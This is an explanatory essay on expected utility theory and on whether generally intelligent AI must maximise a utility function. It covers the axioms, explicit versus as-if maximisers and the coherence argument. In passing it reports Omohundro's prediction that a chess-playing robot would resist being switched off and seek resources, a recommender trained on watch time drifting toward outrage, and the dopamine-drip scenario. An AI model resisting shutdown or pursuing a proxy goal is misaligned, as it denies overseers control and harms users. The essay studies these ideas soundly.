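# Whether Generally Intelligent AI Would Need Utility Functions to Make Good Decisions

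## What it means to use a utility function

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Under the theory, the agent gives every possible result a number for how much it wants that result. For each option, it multiplies each number by the probability of that result and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli reasoned about gambling in roughly this way in 1738. The modern form dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem on which most later work builds.

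In the past two decades, the theory has also become part of a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people who work on AI safety think any generally intelligent AI, meaning one that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, would have to choose as the theory describes, or at least behave as though it did. Others think advanced AI will do neither. The disagreement is partly about the machines themselves and partly verbal, because people use the phrase "has a utility function" to mean quite different things.

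### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a way things can turn out, described fully enough to include everything about it that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, revised August 2025) roughly defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more choiceworthy than B. Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice. The economists' reading is easier to apply to software, since a tester can offer a program two options and record which it picks. But as Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, a pick doesn't show whether the agent preferred that option or was indifferent and chose at random.

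A lottery is a list of outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. For example, a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of a bicycle, a 30% chance of a book and a 60% chance of nothing is a lottery. A sure thing is also a lottery, with a single outcome that has probability 1. The probabilities may be objective chances, as with a fair coin, or the agent's degrees of belief.

A utility function, written u, assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on is

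EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

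The utility of an outcome is different from its value in money. Bernoulli gave the example of a ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. It pays 10,000 ducats on average, but buying it for 9,000 can make sense for a rich man and not for a pauper, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Utility also doesn't have to represent pleasure or self-interest, so an agent that only wants strangers to be well fed can have a utility function too.

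### The four axioms and the theorem

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks, or equally 100, 0 and −8. If the order is all there is, averaging the numbers is meaningless and expected utility theory doesn't work. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, solved this problem in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later found a simpler version of his solution. They used an agent's choices between lotteries to determine how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as which is better.

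The method works only if the agent's preferences fit together in certain ways. Write A ≽ B for "the agent likes A at least as much as B", A ≻ B for "the agent strictly prefers A", and A ~ B for "the agent is indifferent". Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank every pair of options, if only as a tie.
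- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ranking has no loops.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p, B ~ pA + (1−p)C. Nothing is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small its chance.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

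People have long disputed whether a rational agent has to satisfy all four axioms, but the theorem itself is not in dispute. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The second direction is easier to prove. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two real numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is transitive. For continuity, the required probability is p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)), or any p if A and C are equally good. For independence, multiplying both sides of EU(A) ≥ EU(B) by p and adding (1−p)EU(C) preserves the inequality, and the step also works in reverse.

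### Building the numbers from choices

The first direction takes more work to prove, and the proof also gives a method for measuring utility. Suppose an agent is waiting for a parcel, which arrives today in outcome A, tomorrow in B, and never in C. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. We can choose two of the utilities freely, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

We can find u(B) by offering the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, and varying the odds. Suppose it takes the gamble when the chance of A is 95%, but takes B when the chance is 40%. By continuity, it is indifferent at some chance in between, say 70%. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the gamble's expected utility is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the agent likes B exactly as much as this gamble, u(B) = 0.7.

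That answer also determines other choices. An even gamble between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5, less than B's 0.7, so the agent must prefer B. This follows from the axioms. The agent likes B exactly as much as the 70% gamble. By independence, it prefers the 70% gamble to the even one, because the two differ only in where one-fifth of the total probability goes, which is to A in the first and to C in the second. By transitivity, it prefers B to the even gamble. If it chose the even gamble over B, no utility function could represent its preferences.

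The same method reduces any lottery to some chance of the best outcome. Suppose a lottery gives A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3. The agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A, so by independence it can swap one for the other inside the lottery. The total chance of A is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is the lottery's expected utility. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by this chance. Outcomes better than A can be placed on the same scale. If the agent is indifferent between A for certain and an even gamble between C and a new outcome D, then u(D) = 2.

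The swap also assumes that an agent cares only about the final probabilities, not about how many stages the gamble has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built this into their definition of a lottery. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it as a fifth condition, which is why some books count five axioms.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary and doesn't affect how the options rank. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, A has 30, B has 27 and C has 20. The even gamble between A and C then has an expected utility of 25, which is still lower than B's. In general, if u′ = a·u + b with a > 0, the expected utility of every lottery changes from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

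Other changes can alter decisions even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. If the utilities in the umbrella example change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, free hands are still best and getting wet is still worst. But leaving the umbrella at home now has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is meaningless, and the theorem provides no basis for comparing a utility of 10 for one agent with a utility of 10 for another.

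All this assumes that the agent knows the odds, which it usually does not. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do without them. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If it would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows, it thinks rain more likely. Enough such preferences, if they satisfy Savage's six axioms, determine both a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its unit and zero point. But the agent also needs preferences over some very odd acts, such as one that brings total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

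### Explicit maximisers, as-if maximisers and reward

With the theorem in hand, one can pull apart the things people mean when they say that an AI uses a utility function.

Some systems use a utility function in the plainest sense. These explicit maximisers store expected utilities, compare them and take the action with the highest. ACAS Xu, which steers drones away from collisions, is an example. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's five large tables, each covering nearly 90 million possible encounters with another aircraft. For every encounter, the table holds the expected cost of each of five instructions: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Engineers computed these costs in advance. In flight, the system looks up the encounter and issues the instruction with the lowest expected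 cost, or equivalently the highest expected utility if utility is defined as negative cost. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the wider ACAS X family also does some of the averaging in flight. Because its sensors leave some uncertainty about where the other aircraft is, the software weights the table's values by the probability of each possible state.

The tables take up gigabytes, which is a lot for a small drone, so Boniol and colleagues converted each one into a binary decision diagram, a kind of compact flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an instruction. The diagram gives the same instruction as the table for every encounter in the table, but it contains no costs. This makes it an as-if maximiser, meaning that its choices match those of an expected utility maximiser, whatever happens inside it. Somebody watching the drone could not tell whether it was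 using the table or the diagram, but an engineer could. To make the drone more reluctant to turn needlessly, the engineer would have to go back to the costs and build a new diagram, because the existing one has no number to change.

Engineers train some systems with a reward function, the numerical score used in reinforcement learning, where a program tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users but whose measure of success is the time they spend on the platform. Suppose its developers train it with minutes watched as the reward. The reward function is part of the training software and determines how the recommender's internal settings change. Once training is over, the developers could delete it without changing any recommendations. The finished system, if it pursues anything,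 might pursue minutes watched or something that went along with minutes watched during training, such as outrage. So the reward function and the system's own utility function, if it has one, can differ.

Utility and reward are easy to confuse, partly because they coincide in AIXI, a famous mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. By definition, AIXI picks whatever actions maximise its total expected reward. But even in this model, the modeller chooses to equate utility with reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, in part because people trying to align an AI may want to specify the utility function themselves.

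### What the theorem leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that a utility function exists does not show that the agent contains one. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that people who apply decision theory naively start from probabilities and utilities and calculate which act is best, while the usual justification of the theory starts from preferences and derives the probabilities and utilities from them. This mismatch explains a good deal of the confusion about utility functions. When the numbers are derived from preferences, they are the theorist's summary of the agent's choices, and the agent may never have used them.

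Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representing an agent as having certain beliefs and desires does not show that it has them. A cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. In their second example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but keeps acting to protect her. A representation theorem applied to his preferences would still yield his old beliefs and desires. One might object that such a mind is impossible, since preferences are bound up with beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is a further assumption about psychology, which the theorem does not supply.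 Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, adds that the representation is not unique. The same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as one does not assume that the agent combines them by the expected utility rule.

Some philosophers hold that any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function, whatever its internal workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls them constructivists. On their view, the drone's decision diagram has a utility function as much as the table does. This is a legitimate way to use the term, but "the AI has a utility function" then means only that its choices are consistent with one another. It doesn't follow that the AI has a component that stores its goals.

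Whether an AI has an explicit utility function or only behaves as if it were maximising one has practical consequences, which readers of chaosmage's 2017 post *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only* debated in the comments. Lumifer pointed out that if an AI satisfies the axioms, a function describing its preferences exists, but the AI may not know that function or be able to calculate it. TheAncientGeek argued that if an AI doesn't have a utility function as a working part, nobody can make the AI safe by fixing that part. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what a system will choose, but it does matter to someone who wants to correct the system's goals by changing its internals.

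### What counts as a good decision

Whether an AI would need utility functions to make good decisions also depends on what "good" means, and that word too has more than one sense.

A decision procedure can be good because it is effective in practice, meaning that it tends to achieve what the agent or its owner wants in the situations the agent meets, with the time and information it has. It can be good because it never leads to a dominated strategy, which is a course of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Or it can be good by an ideal standard of rationality, which most decision theorists take to be maximising expected utility.

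A decision can meet the ideal standard of consistency and still be bad in practice, and a decision that is good in practice may fail that standard. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. Given its beliefs, the drone may maximise expected utility flawlessly, and so meet the ideal standard, while dangerously setting a pizza down in traffic. The second possibility is illustrated by Ulysses, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce decisions that unfold over time. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home. He expects their song to tempt him to stay on their island for ever, so he has himself tied to the mast and gets home, somewhat humiliated. In practice, this choice is hard to fault. Yet sailing past untied and carrying on would get him home without the humiliation, and would be worse in no way he cares about.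 Whether his choice is dominated depends on whether that course was ever available to him, given that he knew he would not stick to it, and philosophers disagree about how to count such cases.

So an argument that an AI would do badly in one sense, for example by accepting a series of trades that leaves it worse off, does not automatically show that it would do badly in another. An AI's preferences could be inconsistent in a way that no situation it meets ever exposes. That inconsistency would be a flaw by the ideal standard but might do the AI no harm.

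### A norm is not yet a prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls expected utility theory the orthodox normative decision theory, meaning the standard account of how agents should choose. Its entry on rival theories calls it "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", that is, of choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Other theories are defined by how they differ from it. It is still open to dispute, and the same entry surveys serious alternatives for agents that face infinite values, goods they cannot compare, or imprecise probabilities, or that dislike risk more than the theory allows. The theory requires an agent's preferences to be coherent, but not to be sensible or decent.

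People also use the same mathematics to describe how agents actually make decisions, or to predict their choices without making any claim about the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility notes that the mathematics often fails at both for human beings, but that this does not settle how people *should* choose. Arithmetic is likewise the right standard for an accountant's sums, even though it is a poor guide to which mistakes the accountant will make.

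The norm supports a forecast about machines only if something in how people build, train or select AI systems pushes them strongly enough towards the ideal. The ideal agent has a preference between every two lotteries and works out its expected utilities without using any time or memory. Real machines have limited amounts of both, and their developers will make them more consistent only as long as doing so achieves something the developers want.

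The drone tables give a small example of how wide the gap can be, even when engineers know exactly which choices are correct. Before anyone tried decision diagrams, other researchers had trained neural networks to imitate the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables and found that they matched in 92% to 99% of encounters where the drone was supposed to carry on, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it needed to turn. The networks were small, and each was trained on only a slice of the possible encounters, so part of the shortfall may reflect how the comparison was set up. But the tables gave the optimal choice for every one of those encounters, and the builders of a generally intelligent AI could not count on having that information.

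## The case that AI will not or cannot maximise utility, and the case that it must

Part of the dispute over utility functions in AI grew out of stories about obedient machines that go wrong. In one, engineers tell a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that such stories all presuppose one kind of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. An AI of this kind stores its knowledge as symbols that each stand for something in the world, and it uses rules of logic to join them into statements. A separate goal system contains hand-written statements of what the AI is to achieve and a function that scores states of the world, and the AI acts to maximise expected utility.

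Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple elements, many of them meaningless on their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The system's goals work in the same way, so no single statement defines them, and any utilities it calculated would not be pivotal. Loosemore counted no working logical systems at or near human level, but about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, because he classed human brains as this type.

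Loosemore's main objection to the logical design is that it contradicts itself. Such an AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that limited resources cut its searches short. Yet in the stories it treats its conclusions as beyond question, even when its engineers protest that the drip must be a mistake. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and predicts that a machine intelligent enough to notice the contradiction would redesign itself as a swarm.

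This confuses the engineers' mistake of choosing a terrible utility function with a contradiction in the AI's own reasoning. Expected utility theory lets an agent doubt any of its beliefs, including the belief that its plan will work. But if its utility function measures dopamine levels, the AI could accept everything the engineers tell it about what they meant and still rank the dopamine drip highest without contradicting itself, because the function doesn't include what they meant. Loosemore's view of which designs would succeed has held up better. The most general AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which have more in common with the swarm than with the logic engine.

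chaosmage raised a broader doubt in 2017, in reply to *AI Alignment* (2016), a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. chaosmage took Yudkowsky to be arguing that incoherent decisions are foolish, that a generally intelligent AI shouldn't behave foolishly, and that making coherent decisions is the same thing as having a utility function. The post accepts the first and last of these claims and denies that a general AI has to be coherent. The next year Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, came at the matter from ethics, in a paper whose subtitle is "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence).

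Between them, these texts supply four premises for the conclusion that advanced AI will not or cannot maximise expected utility:

1. Humans are the most intelligent agents on the planet, and they have no utility function.
2. Intelligent agents have many goals, and the goals change, whereas a utility function fixes one goal for good.
3. No single scale can hold all the aims that matter ethically.
4. No machine could carry out the computation that maximising expected utility requires.

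The fourth argument is strongest against exact maximisation, since a machine may be able to approximate what it can't compute exactly. The other three arguments don't depend on it.

### Human inconsistency

chaosmage supports the first premise by comparing species. Apes have fewer behaviours than people and switch between them more predictably. Anyone who knows a particular cat can say roughly what it will do on a random day, and earthworms mostly just follow the nutrients around them. The less intelligent the organism, the post argues, the better a model with a utility function fits it.

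Oscar_Cunningham, commenting on the post, replied that an animal can be easy to predict without having consistent preferences, and gave the example of the Sphex wasp. The wasp leaves a paralysed insect by the entrance to its nest, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the insect. If an experimenter moves the insect a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again. It can repeat this many times, by some accounts endlessly. The wasp is following a fixed routine and doesn't adapt when the routine fails, though it looks like an agent trying to feed its young. A person who considers several plans and picks the one they like best is, in this respect, closer to having a utility function than the wasp.

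One wasp can't show how species compare in general, and some evidence supports chaosmage. Bales (2023) notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that people violate the axioms of expected utility theory in various ways, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. One explanation is that finer distinctions leave more room for inconsistency. An animal that sorts its food into two kinds has only one pair to compare, while an animal that distinguishes a hundred kinds has 4,950 pairs to rank consistently.

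The first premise is therefore true in the relevant sense. People do not explicitly maximise utility, and they do not choose as if they did. They still run hospitals and prove theorems, so human-level general intelligence does not require a utility function in either sense. This refutes the view that intelligence and expected utility maximisation are the same thing.

It doesn't follow that inconsistency helps. chaosmage suggests that it does, because human progress has depended on people who spent their lives on fool's errands. The islands of the Pacific could be settled only after people had paddled beyond the horizon, and most of those who tried it died. But an expected utility maximiser will also try things at random when random trials have the best prospects. Oscar_Cunningham points out that mathematicians have studied when such an agent should stop exploring and start using what it has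 found. Much of the benefit chaosmage describes also goes to the species rather than to the explorer. A population of perfectly consistent agents would also try different things if its members had different goals or disagreed about what they would find.

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates two claims: that the first AGI will behave as if it were maximising a utility function, and that AI will do so more and more as it improves well beyond human level. Human inconsistency is direct evidence against the first claim but only weak evidence against the second. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* tries to extend the point to powerful systems generally. It argues that no human or other animal is strongly coherent, that deep learning seems unlikely to produce strong coherence, and that such coherence may even be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. The observation about animals is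 hard to dispute, but the rest is conjecture about systems that nobody has examined yet.

### Several goals at once

The second premise rests partly on a mistake about what utility functions can represent. For chaosmage, to define a utility function is to define a single, unchanging goal, and the nearest human approximations to an agent like that are the least intelligent of us. Oscar_Cunningham answered with a shopper who can buy ten pieces of fruit and whose utility function is

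u = √oranges + √apples.

Ten oranges and no apples give a utility of √10, about 3.16. Nine oranges and one apple give 3 + 1 = 4, and six and four give about 4.45. The shopper buys five of each, which gives the maximum, 2√5, or about 4.47.

The square roots produce this balance because each extra orange adds less than the one before. The first orange adds 1 to the total, the second adds 0.41 and the sixth only 0.21. A shopper who already has five oranges and four apples picks an apple next, because it adds 0.24 and another orange would add only 0.21. The utility function stays the same throughout, though someone watching the purchases one at a time might conclude that the shopper kept changing goals. With the same function and four oranges already at home, the shopper would buy three oranges and seven apples, to finish with seven of each.

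A function can have thousands of such terms, so an agent with many goals can still have a utility function. The example also refutes chaosmage's worry that two agents with different utility functions must be either irrelevant to each other or implacable enemies. Suppose one agent has ten oranges, another has ten apples, and each values only the fruit it holds, in the way just described. If they swap five for five, each agent's utility rises from 3.16 to 4.47. Agents with different utility functions can trade whenever some exchange makes both better off, and there is no such exchange only when their interests are directly opposed.

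The premise's claim about change is harder to dismiss. A person may want to become a monk at twenty and raise a family at forty, with no change in circumstances that explains the switch the way the oranges at home explain the apples. Some would say that this person has a different utility function at each age. TheAncientGeek, another commenter on the post, compared this to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to rescue their theory of the planets. If every change of mind counts as a switch to a new function, nothing a person does could show that they lack one. An agent whose basic aims drift in ways it neither foresees nor endorses isn't maximising a single utility function over its lifetime in any sense that helps predict its behaviour. Whether advanced AI would drift like this depends on how people build and train it.

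### Aims that resist a common scale

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) is about agents that must pursue several objectives at once, none reducible to another. It relies on theorems from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A simple theorem comes from the mere addition paradox, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

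Measure how well each life goes on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and 100 is an excellent one. World A contains a million people at 100. World A+ contains the same million people at 101, plus 999 million others at 1. World Z contains the same billion people as A+, all of them at 2. Many people find each of these judgements compelling:

- A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living.
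- Z is better than A+, because the same people have more wellbeing in total (2,000 million units against 1,100 million) and share it equally.
- A is better than Z, because a million excellent lives are better than a billion that are barely worth living.

If "better than" is transitive, the first two judgements imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the third. So no transitive ranking of the three worlds, and therefore no utility function, can fit all three judgements.

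That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to program an AI with those moral convictions. But many utility functions rank the three worlds consistently. Total wellbeing gives A 100 million, A+ 1,100 million and Z 2,000 million, so it rejects the third judgement. Average wellbeing gives them 100, 1.1 and 2, so it rejects the first. An AI could maximise either one. The theorem therefore counts only against utility functions meant to capture those particular convictions. A rule book that tried to capture them in words, without numbers, would run into the same contradiction.

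Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have uncertain objectives, and describes two forms these could take. In the first, the system's preferences are a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The system would have to leave at least two of the three pairs above unranked, because if it accepted any two of the judgements, transitivity would force it to reject the third. In the second, the system spreads its confidence over several complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities that the judgements are wrong add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be one-third or more. Eckersley uses the term "uncertainty theorems" for such results, which turn a proof that no ranking is satisfactory into a proof of how uncertain the system has to be.

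The second form is closer to ordinary expected utility theory than it looks. A system that is unsure which ranking is right still has to act. If its designers attach utilities to every ranking on a common scale and weight them by probability, the system maximises the weighted average, which is itself a utility function. Following the more probable verdict on each pair avoids the need for a common scale, but it can make the system's preferences circular. Suppose the system gives a probability of one-third to each of three rankings, each of which violates a different one of the judgements. Every judgement then has a probability of two-thirds, so the system prefers A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z.

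The partial order does depart from utility maximisation, because it gives up completeness. A medical system built this way could hand the unranked cases to a doctor, which may well be what its designers want. But Eckersley is making a recommendation to designers. He doesn't show that an AI with a strict utility function is impossible, or that nobody will build one.

People who resist a common scale often do so because they think one shouldn't put a price on a life, which is a simpler objection than those from population ethics. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses an experiment from 2000 in which participants were told about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

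Yudkowsky answers that the money could save other people. Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and would save three lives. If he had bought the machine instead, he would have saved two more people and had $900,000 left over. If no such improvement to Robert's spending is possible, his choices look as though he put a consistent price on a life, at least for purchases that are small compared with the budget, even if he never thought of a number. This is a good reply to the view that the theory doesn't apply to people who refuse to name a price. But the example assumes that Robert has one aim, to save as many lives as possible. Someone who thinks that several aims matter and that none can be measured in terms of the others would reject that assumption.

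### Two kinds of working system

Existing AI systems can test the words "cannot" and "must" more directly than wasps and administrators can.

Game-playing programs are the clearest explicit maximisers, and backgammon is an especially good example because it involves dice. For each possible move, a program can go through the opponent's 21 possible rolls, find the best reply to each, and estimate the value of the resulting position. It averages these estimates, weighted by the probabilities of the rolls, and plays the move with the highest average. A plain win is worth 1 point, and a gammon, a win before the opponent has removed any pieces from the board, is worth 2. Losses count the same amounts against the player. These numbers are the program's utilities, and a programmer can find and edit them. In the last game of a match, when one more point is enough to win, a gammon is worth no more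 than a plain win, so the programmer can change the 2 to a 1 and the program will stop taking risks to win gammons. Chess has no dice, but chess programs also search ahead and compare estimated values, and they have been beating world champions since the 1990s.

So explicit maximisation is possible, and it can produce better decisions than any human makes. Anyone who claims that AI cannot work this way must therefore limit the claim to general intelligence, as chaosmage does while agreeing that a well-designed utility function is just what a program needs to win a game. The rules of backgammon define every legal move and who has won. An AI that ran a company would have no such list of moves, and somebody would have to decide what counted as winning. The success of game programs doesn't show whether anyone could supply a list of options and a definition of winning for the world at large. Their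 success also depends on estimates, because they maximise expected utility as they calculate it and choose worse moves where the calculation is wrong.

Language-model agents, by contrast, have no function written in by a programmer to score outcomes. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue text. In an agent, software runs the model in a loop, so that it writes a command, receives the result and writes the next command. For each fragment of text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible options, and the software selects one.

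Such agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is strong evidence against the view that an AI must have a utility function written into it to make good decisions over a long task. But developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, and a network could have learned to represent and compare the values of outcomes. The agents' choices might also be close to those of an as-if maximiser, which only tests of their choices could show. And software often either passes its tests or fails them, so this work may seldom force an agent to weigh one aim against another, which is where inconsistent preferences would do the most damage.

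### The coherence argument

Most arguments that AI will not or cannot maximise utility concern explicit maximisers or agents with one simple goal. The main opposing argument is that a capable enough agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, even if its internal workings resemble Loosemore's swarm.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the case that AI must maximise utility in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to represent its goals as a utility function and to approximate the rational agent of economics, unless its designers took steps to counteract this. The accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains why. An agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York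 to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle, wasting time and fuel. Competitors have an incentive to find and profit from such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection both push agents towards consistency.

But that pressure removes only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks an AI able to rewrite its own software would look for every possible weakness in itself and fix each one, unless the repair took too many resources.

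Omohundro also predicts that the AI would become an explicit maximiser, but for a different reason. An AI that expects to keep modifying itself needs a clear record of its goals, or a later change might corrupt them. For example, a machine that loved books might end up burning them. This argument concerns the risks of self-modification, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not support it. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, adds that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser of any kind.

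Yudkowsky developed the part of the argument that concerns behaviour. Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Starting with a mushroom slice, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. To avoid this kind of loss, called a money pump, the diner only needs to rank the toppings in some order.

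A second example is meant to show why an agent needs to quantify its preferences as well as rank them. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, a net loss of three apples, because she gave four apples for each orange she bought and accepted only two or three for each one she sold. Yudkowsky argues that if Alice's trades don't fit any consistent exchange rate, she could have rearranged them to end up with more of some fruit and no less of any other. An agent that avoids such losses therefore acts as though it assigned relative values to everything it wants.

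Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the more cautious claim that strong and general enough optimisation should remove any incoherence that humans could easily work out in advance. A powerful AI might still act inconsistently in ways too subtle for people to notice, and they could not model it better than by treating it as consistent. This claim is about how the AI would look to us, so it could be true even of an AI that was quite far from perfectly consistent.

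Bales, a philosopher, sets the argument out in three premises, which he calls Exploitability, Avoidance and Informativeness:

1. An agent that violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that brings it a guaranteed loss.
2. Artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that such an AI behaves as if it were maximising expected utility helps people make useful predictions about what it will do.

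The first two premises imply that the AI will satisfy all four axioms, and so, by the representation theorem, that it will be an as-if maximiser. The money pumps are supposed to establish the first premise, with a separate pump for each axiom. The case for the second is that developers will put a great deal of effort into making these systems competent. They will work on the systems directly, keep and improve the most capable ones and drop the rest, and use AI to speed up the process. If exploitability makes a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove it.

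The third premise isn't needed to derive the conclusion, but without it the conclusion has little practical interest. For example, Omohundro predicts in his talk that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games, and that it would try to acquire resources, because they would help it win more. These predictions assume not only that the robot has a utility function, but that the function rewards winning games and will continue to do so. Bales argues that all three premises are false as they stand, but that a weaker argument may survive, in which the pressure to avoid exploitation moves advanced AI closer to expected utility maximisation, but not all the way.

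## Whether good decisions must obey transitivity, independence and continuity

The simplest argument for maximising expected value appeals to the long run and needs no axioms or money pumps. Bales gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Someone who takes the bet once has an even chance of losing money, but over 100 bets they can expect to gain about £300. They would end up behind only if the coin landed heads 28 times or fewer, which has a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. Over many independent bets the average result gets close to the expected value, so always choosing the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly earn more in the long run.

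*Decisions under risk*, a set of study notes, lists some standard objections to the long-run argument. Humans have no long run, a gambler with finite wealth who keeps playing a fair game eventually goes broke, and it isn't clear how the argument applies to a decision that comes up only once. The last objection is the most serious. For a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation once, the average result of a thousand such operations isn't a possible outcome. An AI that runs as thousands of copies would have a longer run of routine choices than a person, but that wouldn't help with a choice it makes once and can't reverse.

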